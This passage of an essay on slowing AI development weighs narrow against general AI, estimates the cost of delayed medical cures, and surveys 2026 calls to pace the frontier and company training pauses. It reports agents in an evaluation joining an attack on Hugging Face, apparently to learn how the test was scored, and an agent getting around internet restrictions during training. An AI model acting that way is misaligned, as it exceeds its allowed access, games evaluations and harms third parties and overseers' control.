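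AI shares some features with technologies that were successfully banned and some with those where bans failed. Training the most powerful models takes huge data centres and advanced chips, and ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced ones. Since 2018, the United States has pressed ASML to restrict sales to China. Several people in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead is very hard to copy, and he thinks catching up might take well over a decade. But many companies and governments want powerful AI, and once someone has trained a model, a thief can copy it as easily as any other file.

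### Narrow and general optimisers

Differential development could also mean favouring some optimisers over others. AlphaFold predicts protein structures, and the controllers described earlier manage plasmas. Neither can make its own plans or try to escape the laboratory. A general agent, an AI system that plans and acts independently across many kinds of task, could do more of the work needed to get from a protein's structure to a medicine, but it could also take actions that nobody intended.

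This danger has already appeared in practice. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

If people relied on narrow AI for ten years before switching to general AI, later cures would arrive about eight years late under the following assumptions. Amodei forecasts that general AI would make biology progress about ten times as fast, which is a generous estimate, and suppose narrow tools only double the pace. Ten years of narrow tools would then bring twenty years' worth of progress, while ten years of general AI would bring a hundred. After switching, people would need eight more years to reach the same point.

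About 62 million people die each year. If those cures would have prevented one death in ten, an eight-year delay would lead to about 50 million deaths. For someone who counts only deaths among people alive today, that is as bad as a 0.6% chance of extinction. If the cures would have prevented nine deaths in ten, the delay would be as bad as about a 5.5% chance. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10%, so a decade of safety work that cut that to 5% would easily justify the wait in the first case but not quite in the second. Anyone who also counts future generations would find the wait worthwhile in both cases.

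These figures exclude any effects of general AI outside medicine, and they rest on the assumptions that people use the ten years to make it safer and that narrow systems are harmless. But the drug-discovery model that proposed thousands of toxic compounds was also a narrow optimiser. Somebody still has to choose a narrow system's goal and act on its answer, so keeping systems narrow removes some of the danger from accidents but much less of the danger from malicious users.

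Companies have strong reasons not to stop at narrow systems. Sandberg thinks AI is so desirable that the most plausible way to avoid its risks is to make it safe rather than give it up. A middle course would be to build general systems but use them mainly for safety research at first. This would resemble the brief pause before deployment that Bostrom recommends.

### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

By the middle of 2026, some of the people building general AI were asking for ways to slow it down. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that OpenAI had called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when safety work needs time to keep up. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,224 signatures according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). *More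 than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives.

The statement asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical tools and institutions that a slowdown would need. It did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the appeal went to the government because no lab can risk slowing down alone.

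Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what agents might do outside their assigned task. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that more powerful agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

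He believed that "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, provided that people used the time for alignment. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

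Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon did the same. The other steps are harder. Amodei accepts that some agreements between companies raise legal problems and would need government support. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he wants tighter limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

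By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their work. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's later, broader pause in September.

| Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
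| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | External cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and running its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident that it had extra safeguards |

The September pause followed an incident in which an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. That month, Reuters also reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

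Little is known about how much these pauses set companies back. A company can keep selling its existing models while it stops training new ones, so it probably loses mostly time. A two-week pause would use up about 15% of a three-month lead over rivals. The pauses show that companies will sometimes stop valuable work even when no law requires it. But most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong, and each company's rivals could carry on.

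A longer slowdown would need governments. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* newspaper called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That reaction is unsurprising, because under his conditions on chips China would have to accept a slowdown that keeps it behind.

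In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how carefully people build and govern it, and so rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. This is a fair criticism of models such as Jones's, in which the planner can only accept or refuse a given risk. The essay also proposes principles for legislation, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

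Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would have the United States resume, but only as fast as it must to stay ahead. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead.

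Much of their disagreement depends on how fast safety research works. If the risk of disaster starts at 20% and research cuts it by 90% a year, it falls to 1% in about 16 months, which fits Amodei's "extra year or two". At 50% a year it takes more than four years, and at 10% a year about 28. America could perhaps manage a 16-month delay without China's agreement, but hardly a 28-year one. Nobody has yet measured which rate is closest to the truth.
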